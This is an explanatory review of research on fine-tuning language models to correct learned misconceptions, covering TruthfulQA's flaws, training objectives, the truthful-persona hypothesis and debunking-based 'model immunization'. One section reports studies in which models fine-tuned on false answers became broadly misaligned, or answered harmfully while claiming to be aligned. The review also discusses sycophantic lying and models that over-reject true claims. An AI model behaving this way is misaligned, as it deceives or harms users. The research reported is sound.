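# Fine-tuning language models on corrections and factuality rankings to remove learned misconceptions

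## What a learned misconception is and how fine-tuning works on it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text, based on what came before. Developers first train it on a large body of human writing, much of it from the web, and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Human writing contains both true and false beliefs, and the model learns both. Researchers have tried to remove the false ones by fine-tuning models on truthful answers, debunked claims paired with corrections, machine-written documents that state the correct fact, and answers ranked or rewarded for accuracy. It is much less clear whether this training also corrects errors that the examples don't mention.

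A learned misconception is a false claim that many people state and that a language model has learned from their text. For example, many people have written that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. If those warnings outnumber the debunkings, a model that predicts text well will give the arthritis ending a high probability after the words "If you crack your knuckles a lot". The false answer is then a result of successful training. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, put the knuckle question to GPT-3, a leading OpenAI model of the time, it answered that you may develop arthritis. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the text the model learned from.

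A fabrication comes from a gap in what the model learned, rather than from a false claim in its training data. Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, and it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. Nobody on the web claims that the product is 14812. The model had not learned multiplication well enough, so it produced a number of roughly the right form. The same happens when someone asks for the birthplace of an obscure surveyor. People often call both fabrications and misconceptions "hallucinations", since both are false statements presented as fact, but the remedies differ. A larger model with more data should multiply better, but it should also reproduce the knuckle myth more faithfully.

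The difference usually shows when a model is asked the same question many times and its words are sampled partly at random. The answers about the surveyor name a dozen different towns, because no town is much more probable than the others, while the answers about the knuckles mostly agree. There are exceptions, since a model may repeat one invented date, and the answers may disagree about a myth with many published debunkings. Still, a method that detects errors by looking for disagreement will catch many fabrications but miss the typical misconception.

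### TruthfulQA, then and now

Most research on misconceptions uses the same test. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 short questions, which cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Each question has true and false reference answers and a supporting source. They tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They drew on that experience to write the other 380, which they did not pre-test.

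When questions are chosen because one model gets them wrong, the cause of some errors may be odd phrasing rather than a myth. To check for this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these, as usual. They also paraphrased the original questions, which barely changed the scores. Phrasing was therefore not the main cause of the errors, though the researchers acknowledge that subtler weaknesses are harder to rule out.

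In the 2021 results, the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model did 17% worse than a model from the same family that was 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

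That pattern has since disappeared. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, found that the top scorers were now often the most capable models. Even base models, which have had no fine-tuning, seemed to improve with size. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was probably close to human level, although they had no human score for the format they used. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and they took this as a sign that the later training makes models more truthful. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), a paper by the developers of the model of that name, lists five more recent models with scores from 73% (Qwen3-32B) to 82% (Qwen3-235B). Its table does not give the test format, which greatly affects TruthfulQA scores.

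The original TruthfulQA task asks the model to write an answer. Many researchers prefer the multiple-choice version because it is easier to grade, but its options can give away the correct answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the question. For example, options that paraphrase each other can be ruled out, since only one option is correct. Evans and colleagues responded with a two-choice version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, of similar length where possible. Models' relative scores were similar on both versions, so Evans and colleagues think the older results probably stand.

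In the two-choice version too, a model can often pick the true answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options alone, and it picked the true one 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, got 68.9%, where guessing gives 50%, from a simple statistical classifier that uses six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier relies mostly on negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that some of this difference is unavoidable, because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a myth.

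This doesn't prove that an ordinary chatbot takes the shortcut. As Chandak and colleagues note, a model that sees both the question and the options need not rely on such cues. The worry is much more serious for a model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, because fine-tuning supplies the same labels from which these classifiers learned the cues. Namjoo and colleagues built a set of misconception questions in which the false answer has the denial, the hedging and the extra length, and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark scored 27% on this set, well below guessing, because it had learned more about how true answers are worded than about the facts. The same classifier scored 45% when trained on 476 pairs chosen so that the cues nearly cancel.

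Test items also appear in the text that models train on, a problem called contamination. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for benchmark questions together with their answers and found 47% of TruthfulQA. Their detector missed more copies than it wrongly flagged, so the true share is probably higher. Across the twelve benchmarks they audited, models tended to score better on the items that were online. Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes.

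A good score also may not carry over to real use, where people usually build a myth into a request for help rather than pose it as a quiz question. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a test on real health questions that rest on a false assumption, GPT-5 addressed the assumption 88% of the time and accommodated it 73% of the time. It must often have corrected the user and then answered as if the user had been right.

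### What the training does to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Someone supplies a question and a target answer, and training adjusts the model so that the target becomes more probable. The quantity to be made small, the loss, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of one) of the target answer, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The model's weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training changes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns. For the target "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis", the token "not" adds 3.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

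The loss formula does not include the false answer. The myth loses probability only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "not" must lower that of something else. The formula also gives an opening "No" the same weight as a token that carries the fact, so a model can lower the loss partly by learning how corrections are usually worded.

Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers. The model writes an answer, some outside procedure gives it a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, the process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to make this quantity large:

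$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average. In the first term it is taken over questions $x$ and the answers $y$ that the current model writes, and in the second over questions only. $r(x,y)$ is the reward. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point, and the dot stands for all possible answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average, over the current model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

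The exact best solution to this trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives the arthritis answer 99% and the correct answer 1%, and a checker gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the arthritis answer 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct answer's multiplier is about 22,000 and its probability ends above 99%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is 7.4 and the probability reaches only 7%. The formula raises the probability of whichever answer has the higher reward, true or not, so a reward based on the model's own confidence would push the arthritis answer even closer to 100%, an effect known as sharpening.

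Real training may also fall well short of the ideal solution because it can only reward answers the model produces. If the correct answer has a 1% chance and the model writes eight answers per question, about 8% of these sets will include a correct answer. In the other 92%, all eight answers receive a reward of zero, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. Misconceptions are difficult for both reinforcement learning and error detection because the sampled answers agree.

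Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward. Its raw material is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. The derivation starts by assuming that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards. The exact solution above ties each answer's reward to how far its probability has moved from the reference model. So one can replace the reward difference with a difference in probabilities, and the reward drops out:

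$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity $g(y)$ is positive if the current model gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The other symbols are defined as before, and training averages the loss over all pairs. At the start, the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as $g(y_w)$ rises relative to $g(y_l)$.

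Preference training has an advantage over SFT for correcting a misconception, since the myth can be the rejected answer in a pair and training pushes against it directly. But the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall while the correct answer becomes less probable, provided that the myth's probability falls faster. The freed probability may go to a third answer that nobody has checked. The results also depend heavily on who or what decides which answer is preferred.

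### Three outcomes that one score can hide

A developer might fine-tune a model on a few hundred corrected myths, including the knuckle one, and see its TruthfulQA score go up. The simplest possibility is that the model has learned only those corrections. It would then answer the knuckle question correctly, even in new wordings, but still repeat a myth that wasn't in the training data, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. That is useful, but someone has to find and list every myth in advance.

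Training may also have changed the model's answer about the mirror, although no training example mentioned it. The three formulas don't guarantee this, because each refers only to the answers it was given. For the correction to carry over, the two myths would have to share something inside the model. For example, the model may have learned to distinguish truthful writers from careless ones, and training on true answers could make it more likely to write like the truthful ones. To detect carry-over, researchers need to test the model on held-out myths, which are kept out of training. These should not be near-copies of the trained myths, and the test format must not give the answer away.

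The remaining possibility is that the model has only become more cautious, and denies, hedges or declines more often whatever the question. TruthfulQA's truthfulness score doesn't distinguish this well from real correction, because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. They therefore graded informativeness separately. In 2021, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully but only 21% both truthfully and informatively, compared with 94% and 87% for the human baseline. Changing the prompt shifted GPT-3's truthfulness considerably but barely changed its share of answers that were both true and informative. UnifiedQA, the only model family in the comparison already fine-tuned to answer questions, was generally more truthful than the GPT models but also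 the least informative.

A cautious model that has learned to deny claims will also deny true ones, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer or an odd-sounding but well-documented fact. An experiment that tests only on myths cannot detect this, because denying a myth is nearly always correct.

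## Training on truthful answers and testing on unseen questions

The most direct test of whether corrections carry over is to train a model on some of TruthfulQA's questions and ask it the rest. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, did this with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions and very weak by today's standards. They used SFT on truthful answers to a random 80% of the questions, went through that set 30 times, and tested the model on the other 164. They trained with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model and adjusts only those.

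The questions concern unrelated facts, so a better score on the test questions should not come from facts in the training answers. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model decide whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with false answers as the targets, and trained two more copies of Alpaca on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two general question-answering datasets. For a test outside TruthfulQA, they turned a set of misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, into 83 questions, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA's.

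The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals. The automatic grader is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge answers to TruthfulQA. The human graders were the researchers themselves.

| Alpaca trained on | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
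| Truthful answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

The gain on TruthfulQA is large, at 26 points by human grading and 35 by automatic grading. Joshi and colleagues also tested a harder split, leaving whole groups of categories out of training, such as the 283 questions on specialized subjects like health, law and economics. The model still improved on the held-out group, and scored close to the model trained on all categories.

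Training on just 5% of the questions, about 40, raised truthfulness substantially, and training on 20% worked as well as training on 80%. Without any training, putting 20 examples in the prompt also had a clear effect, but 10 examples did not.

The BIG-bench results are much less encouraging. Truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it by more than 23. The experiment clearly shows that the effect of untruthful training carries over to BIG-bench, but not that the effect of truthful training does.

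### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues attribute the carry-over to how training text is produced, by different sources with their own beliefs and styles. Sources that tend to be truthful also resemble each other in other ways, such as a formal tone or agreement on certain facts, so they form a group with what the researchers call a shared persona. A model predicts text better if it can infer which group is writing, so it learns to do this. When someone asks it a question, it infers a likely group from the wording and answers as that group would.

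One can write this as a weighted average:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\lambda)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $\lambda$ a group of writers. $p(\lambda\mid x)$ is the weight the model gives to that group, and $p(y\mid x,\lambda)$ is the probability that the group would give that answer. Suppose truthful writers would say 5% of the time that a broken mirror brings bad luck, and careless writers 90% of the time. If the truthful group has a weight of 0.3, the model gives the bad-luck answer a probability of about 65%. If training on examples that don't mention mirrors raises the weight to 0.9, the probability drops to about 14%.

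On this account, fine-tuning changes how much weight the model gives each group of sources without changing each group's answers, which would explain why training on only 40 questions has a large effect. It also implies that fine-tuning won't remove a myth that careful sources repeat as often as careless ones. Joshi and colleagues accept this limit, and say that models could not generalize to contexts where the training data contained no truthful statements.

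Their evidence from inside the model is modest. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, which is better than guessing. The probe may partly be detecting which questions are hard. It beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, so topic can't be the whole explanation, but it worked much better on economics than on stereotypes. The researchers suggest there may be many smaller groups of truthful writers.

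Researchers can't rearrange the web to test the claim about training text, so Joshi and colleagues built a small dataset of arithmetic equations instead. Each equation starts with a label for the "agent" who wrote it. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. The researchers picked one meaning at random to count as true. They trained small transformers from scratch on these equations. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three, which left the fourth for testing.

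In one version of this world, A and B were mostly truthful on every operator and C was mostly untruthful. A model trained on it favoured the true answer for G, who had been truthful on the other three operators, and the false answer for D, who had been untruthful on those three. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap, so there was no truthful group. This pattern did not hold there, and the model favoured the false answer for G because the training agent most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator.

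This experiment is good evidence that a model can extend a group's habits to a new case. But it isn't evidence about truth itself, because the label "true" was assigned at random and the model would have behaved the same way with the labels swapped. Every line also names the agent, which makes the inference easy.

Another result from the arithmetic models may matter more for fine-tuning. Just before the model answered, probes could decode both the true and the false answer from its activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, compared with 24% to 48% for answers to unrelated operations. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one. If large language models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they select, but Joshi and colleagues left that question for later work.

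Whether true and false statements cluster in ordinary text is a separate question. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of events were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But a "certainly false" label generally means that the event didn't happen, which the article may have reported correctly, so this is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

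They also showed that a model can learn the pattern without differences in style. They trained small transformers on pairs of facts in which both were correct or both were random. If the first fact is false, the second probably is too, so a model that can detect this predicts better. With many possible answers, the improvement is one bit per prediction when half of the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models first memorized the facts and later learned to separate true from false.

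However, "true" in this setting means the most frequent answer, and for misconceptions the most frequent answer may be false. A model that classified answers by frequency alone would label the knuckle myth as true. To label it correctly, a model would need another clue, such as which kinds of writers repeat the myth, and the toy model leaves out that part of the persona hypothesis.

### Could something simpler explain the gain?

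The copies of Alpaca trained on TriviaQA and MS MARCO had the same amount of practice at answering questions, but neither became more truthful, so practice can't explain the improvement in truthfulness.

A much more serious alternative explanation is that the model learned to be cautious. Joshi and colleagues report how often answers were truthful but not how often they were informative, so a model that had learned to decline would have looked like a success. Training on TruthfulQA even encourages declining, because the best reference answer to some of the questions is "I have no comment", as *TruthFlow* (2025), a paper on correcting a model's activations, points out. The reverse experiment doesn't rule out caution either, because training on confident false answers would presumably make a model hedge less.

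In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed a method that shifts a model's activations while it answers, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a baseline. For the baseline, they fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA-7B on 5% of TruthfulQA, encouraging true answers and discouraging false ones. They alternated this with training on ordinary web text to keep the model from drifting too far.

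Truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 47.1%, but the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 30.5% to 36.1%. Dividing the second score by the first suggests that the share of informative answers fell from about 97% to about 77%, so much of the apparent gain came from less informative answers. On the multiple-choice version, where the model ranks given answers by probability, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 24.2%. It should have risen if the training had made true claims more probable than false ones.

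Li and colleagues also put example questions and answers in the prompt without changing the model. This gave 49.5% on truthfulness, 49.5% on the combined score, and 32.5% on multiple-choice accuracy. Prompting beat fine-tuning on all three measures with almost no loss of informativeness, which is consistent with the model already having better answers available. Their model and training differed from those of Joshi and colleagues, so one can't simply subtract the lost informativeness from the earlier result. Still, at least some of Alpaca's gain probably came from more cautious answers.

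The gain might also come from regularities that TruthfulQA's questions share. Holding out whole categories doesn't exclude this, since the same people wrote all 817 questions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many of the questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. They control for this with the BIG-bench test, where the truthful model's gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Even a clear gain would have left some doubt, because a model that habitually answers "no" may also score well on BIG-bench's misconceptions. The experiment didn't include true claims that sound false, which would have shown whether the model had learned to correct misconceptions or just to deny claims.

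It is hardest to tell whether the model had already learned the right answers, because the persona hypothesis assumes that it had. Forty questions about other subjects can't have supplied the facts. Li and colleagues found that a probe on one small part of LLaMA-7B could tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones 83% of the time, far more often than the model itself answered truthfully. Some of that accuracy may come from wording, since simple classifiers can also pick out many of the true answers from surface features. Even if the model has the knowledge, nothing in the TruthfulQA results requires the persona hypothesis's further claim that the model organizes it by type of writer. A model with a general representation of which claims are well supported could improve in the same way.

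### The same experiments on newer models

Much of the newer work trains models on falsehoods to learn how fine-tuning can damage a model. An early example is *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), a study of safety weaknesses in OpenAI's developer tools. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers that endorsed conspiracy theories. Before this training, GPT-4 answered all of their test questions truthfully.

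Afterwards, the results depended heavily on the question format. On open-ended questions worded as in training, GPT-4 was truthful only 6.6% of the time, on trained and unseen topics alike. A new wording raised this to 60% on unseen topics. When asked for a plain yes or no, it was truthful 80% of the time on unseen topics, and when it also had to explain, its yes-or-no answers were 100% truthful. Pelrine and colleagues call the carry-over partial and expect that more training data would extend it. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 15 unseen topics, so the smaller differences mean little. But truthfulness fell from 100% to 6.6% in one format and didn't fall in another, so GPT-4 may have learned to argue for conspiracies mainly when a prompt resembled the training prompts, rather than adopting an untruthful persona for every answer.

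In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran the untruthful experiment on a much stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower is that it is in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Hardly anyone believes these wrong answers, so they are not misconceptions.

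After fine-tuning, the model also gave wrong answers to held-out questions, and these were about as wrong as those it had trained on. So the spread of false answers to new questions is not limited to weak 2023 models. Yet when the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers, the model still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones. As with the SFT baseline of Li and colleagues, the training changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the options. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning selects among answers the model already has, and it gives reason to doubt that a few truthful examples will change what a model has learned.

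The training also affected behaviour unrelated to facts. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Researchers call this spread from narrow training emergent misalignment, and several explain it with something like personas. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many domains activates internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, and a small amount of harmless data can reverse the effect. This reversal resembles Alpaca's quick response to a few dozen examples.

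*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced such features to web text about villains and domination, as one would expect if models learn characters from their training text. But fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably produce misalignment, while machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did, so the form of the examples must matter as well as the kind of writer they suggest. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned, which would be surprising if a single character controlled everything the model writes.

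Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that some directions inside language models track truth across many domains, while others work in only one domain. Probes trained in one domain usually worked in others, but they failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The domain-specific directions were better for steering the model. Fine-tuning that stops a model from repeating a myth on quiz questions may therefore do little when a user's request assumes the myth is true.

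There is less evidence on training with truthful answers. The closest recent result comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), which tested a variant of DPO that accounts for whether each answer in a pair contains a hallucination. Although the training pairs did not come from TruthfulQA, this variant raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the one true option on that benchmark from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The SFT baseline on LLaMA-7B did not improve ranking in this way. However, a model can raise its multiple-choice score by favouring phrasing typical of true answers.

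*Knowingly Wrong* also raises the possibility that correcting a model that really holds a myth could make it misaligned. In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false fact at a time, for 12 facts where it had strongly preferred the truth. The more a probe showed that the model still represented the true fact after training, the more misaligned its answers to unrelated questions were (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one outlier). They point out that an update that contradicts what a model has learned conflicts with its existing knowledge just as a falsehood would, even if the update is true. They did not train on true corrections of myths, so the risk there is a guess. But it is a reason to check whether a corrected model represents the correction as true, as well as whether it repeats it.

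## Training on debunked claims paired with corrections

Fact-checkers have published thousands of debunkings that quote a false claim in full and explain what is wrong with it, whereas a truthful answer to a TruthfulQA question often leaves the myth unstated. These debunkings are a convenient source of training data. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on false claims paired with corrections and called the method model immunization. By analogy with vaccination, a small dose of labelled falsehoods mixed with truthful material should teach a model to reject falsehoods in general.

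### What one training example teaches

The researchers collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false. The political claims came from LIAR, a dataset of rulings by the website PolitiFact. The health claims came from Health Feedback, a network of scientists who review health news, and the science claims came from Snopes and the news agency AFP. The researchers paired each claim with a correction drawn from the fact-checker's explanation, and mixed these pairs with 30,609 questions and answers from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

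In an earlier pilot, researchers trained a model to produce a refutation when given a false claim, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. The claim is the input and the target is a correction, perhaps "No. The wall is very long, but it is too narrow to make out from space without magnification." This setup implies the usual SFT loss, which covers only the correction's tokens. If the loss also covered the claim's tokens, the same example would train the model to write that the wall is visible from space.

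The method trains the model's reply to someone who has just stated a myth. Raza and colleagues describe this as direct negative supervision on falsehoods, but the loss doesn't directly lower the probability that the model will state the myth unprompted, for example by naming the Great Wall when a user asks which human structures astronauts can see. That answer may improve too, but only if the correction generalizes to questions that don't mention the myth.

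Every bare claim in the training mixture is false, and every question gets a plain answer. A model could therefore get a fairly low loss by opening with a denial whenever the input is a statement, even if the statement is true. The obvious remedy is to add true claims with a confirmation as the target. PolitiFact could supply them, since it also rates claims as true.

The researchers recommend a dose of 5 to 10% of tokens. However, 1,611 is exactly 5% of the 32,220 examples in the mixture, so they seem to have counted examples rather than tokens. The difference could be large, because a SQuAD answer is usually a few words long and a correction is at least a sentence. If the average correction had 30 tokens and the average answer four, corrections would supply about 28% of the tokens that count towards the loss. If someone repeated the experiment with longer truthful answers, corrections would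 make up a much smaller share of those tokens, even at 5% of the examples.

The number of claims is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 1,847 rather than 1,611. The extra 236 may include the 200 claims kept for testing, but that would leave 36 unexplained.

### How much the scores improved

The researchers fine-tuned four small models with LoRA for three epochs, which took about two hours per model on a single GPU. They measured each model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of 200 held-out false claims it rejected. The table gives both as percentages, before and after training with the 5% dose.

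| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Rejection before | Rejection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8 | 76.0 |

With 200 test claims, the margin of error on each rejection rate is about 6 or 7 points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 points. That is surprising for models from different developers and generations, so the result is worth replicating. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell by half a point on average.

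The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Share of debunked claims | TruthfulQA | Rejection of false claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit appears by the 5% dose. At the 20% dose, the model scores 3.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. Raza and colleagues report a loss of 1.9 points, which is the drop from the 10% dose to the 20% dose.

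The 0% row is the original model, with no fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned only on the 30,609 ordinary SQuAD questions would be a better control, because comparing with the original model can't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of those questions. SQuAD probably isn't responsible for the improvement, because Joshi and colleagues found that ordinary question-answering data made Alpaca no more truthful. The rise between 2% and 5% also suggests that the corrections matter.

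But the larger doses probably differ in more than the share of corrections. A 10% dose alongside 30,609 truthful pairs would need about 3,400 debunked claims, and a 20% dose about 7,650. The researchers had at most 1,847, so they must have repeated claims or cut the number of truthful pairs. Either change could affect MMLU scores by itself.

### Does the training carry over to other subjects?

To test this, the researchers trained a model on health claims only. It rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They describe the transfer to science and politics as "partial but meaningful".

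These numbers can't establish transfer without the rates before training. On the mixed test set, the original models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of false claims. If the rates for politics and science were similar, health training raised both considerably. But PolitiFact reserves its lowest rating for ridiculous claims, so the original model might already have rejected 60% of the political ones, in which case almost nothing transferred. The 22-point gap between health and politics is also hard to interpret without these rates, because political claims may be harder to judge regardless of training.

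The samples are probably small as well. If the 200 test claims were split evenly, each subject would have about 67, giving a margin of error of 11 or 12 points for politics and science. The subjects may also overlap, because Snopes and AFP check many health rumours.

If the transfer is real, the model must have learned something more general than the facts in the corrections, since facts about vaccines don't help anyone decide whether a senator has misquoted a budget figure. The truthful-persona hypothesis would attribute the transfer to the kind of writer the corrections suggest, while Raza and colleagues attribute it to the language of the false claims. They list six patterns that make falsehoods persuasive, including vague attribution ("Some experts believe"), invented citations, emotional language, and questions that assume something false, such as asking when the government admitted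 the cover-up. On their account, a model that has seen enough labelled examples learns to recognize these patterns and can then reject claims it has never encountered.

Learning to judge claims by their language would help only partly, because many misconceptions are not worded sensationally. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" reads just like "Smoking causes lung cancer". A model that relied on language would accept the knuckle myth and reject a true report with a sensational headline. One could test for this by writing each true and each false claim in both a plain and a sensational style. If the model's verdicts followed the style, as those of Namjoo and colleagues' classifier did, the training would have taught it very little about the facts.

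### Over-rejection

A simpler explanation for all of the rejection results is that the models learned to reject claims whether or not they were true. The researchers do not report a rejection rate for true claims, and a program that replied "That is false" to every input would score 100% on their test.

To measure whether a model can tell true claims from false ones, one needs two rates. Let $h$ be the share of false claims that it rejects and $f$ the share of true claims that it rejects. A simple measure of discrimination is

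$$J = h - f$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a model that rejects true and false claims equally often. Suppose the original model rejects 46% of false claims and 10% of true ones, so $J$ is 0.36. After training, it rejects 76% of false claims. If it still rejects 10% of true claims, $J$ has risen to 0.66 and the training has worked very well. If it now rejects 40% of true claims, $J$ is still 0.36 and the model has only become more negative. The published rejection rates fit both cases.

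The other two tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, don't show whether the model has learned to deny claims regardless of their truth. That habit would raise TruthfulQA scores too. MMLU consists of exam questions with fixed options, so a model that wrongly rejected true claims in conversation could still do well on it.

The researchers do name a related risk, over-refusal. They warn that a model trained on a lot of health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines even for educational purposes, and they ask how much immunization is too much. Over-refusal, a failure to answer, is fairly easy to notice. Over-rejection may be worse for the user, who is confidently told that something true is false.

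They describe their argument as mainly conceptual and their experiments as preliminary, using small models and a limited set of claims. They also acknowledge that new falsehoods appear faster than anyone can collect them, so the method depends on generalization and might need regular "booster" training. They add that people disagree about what counts as misinformation, and that most fact-checking covers widely spoken languages.

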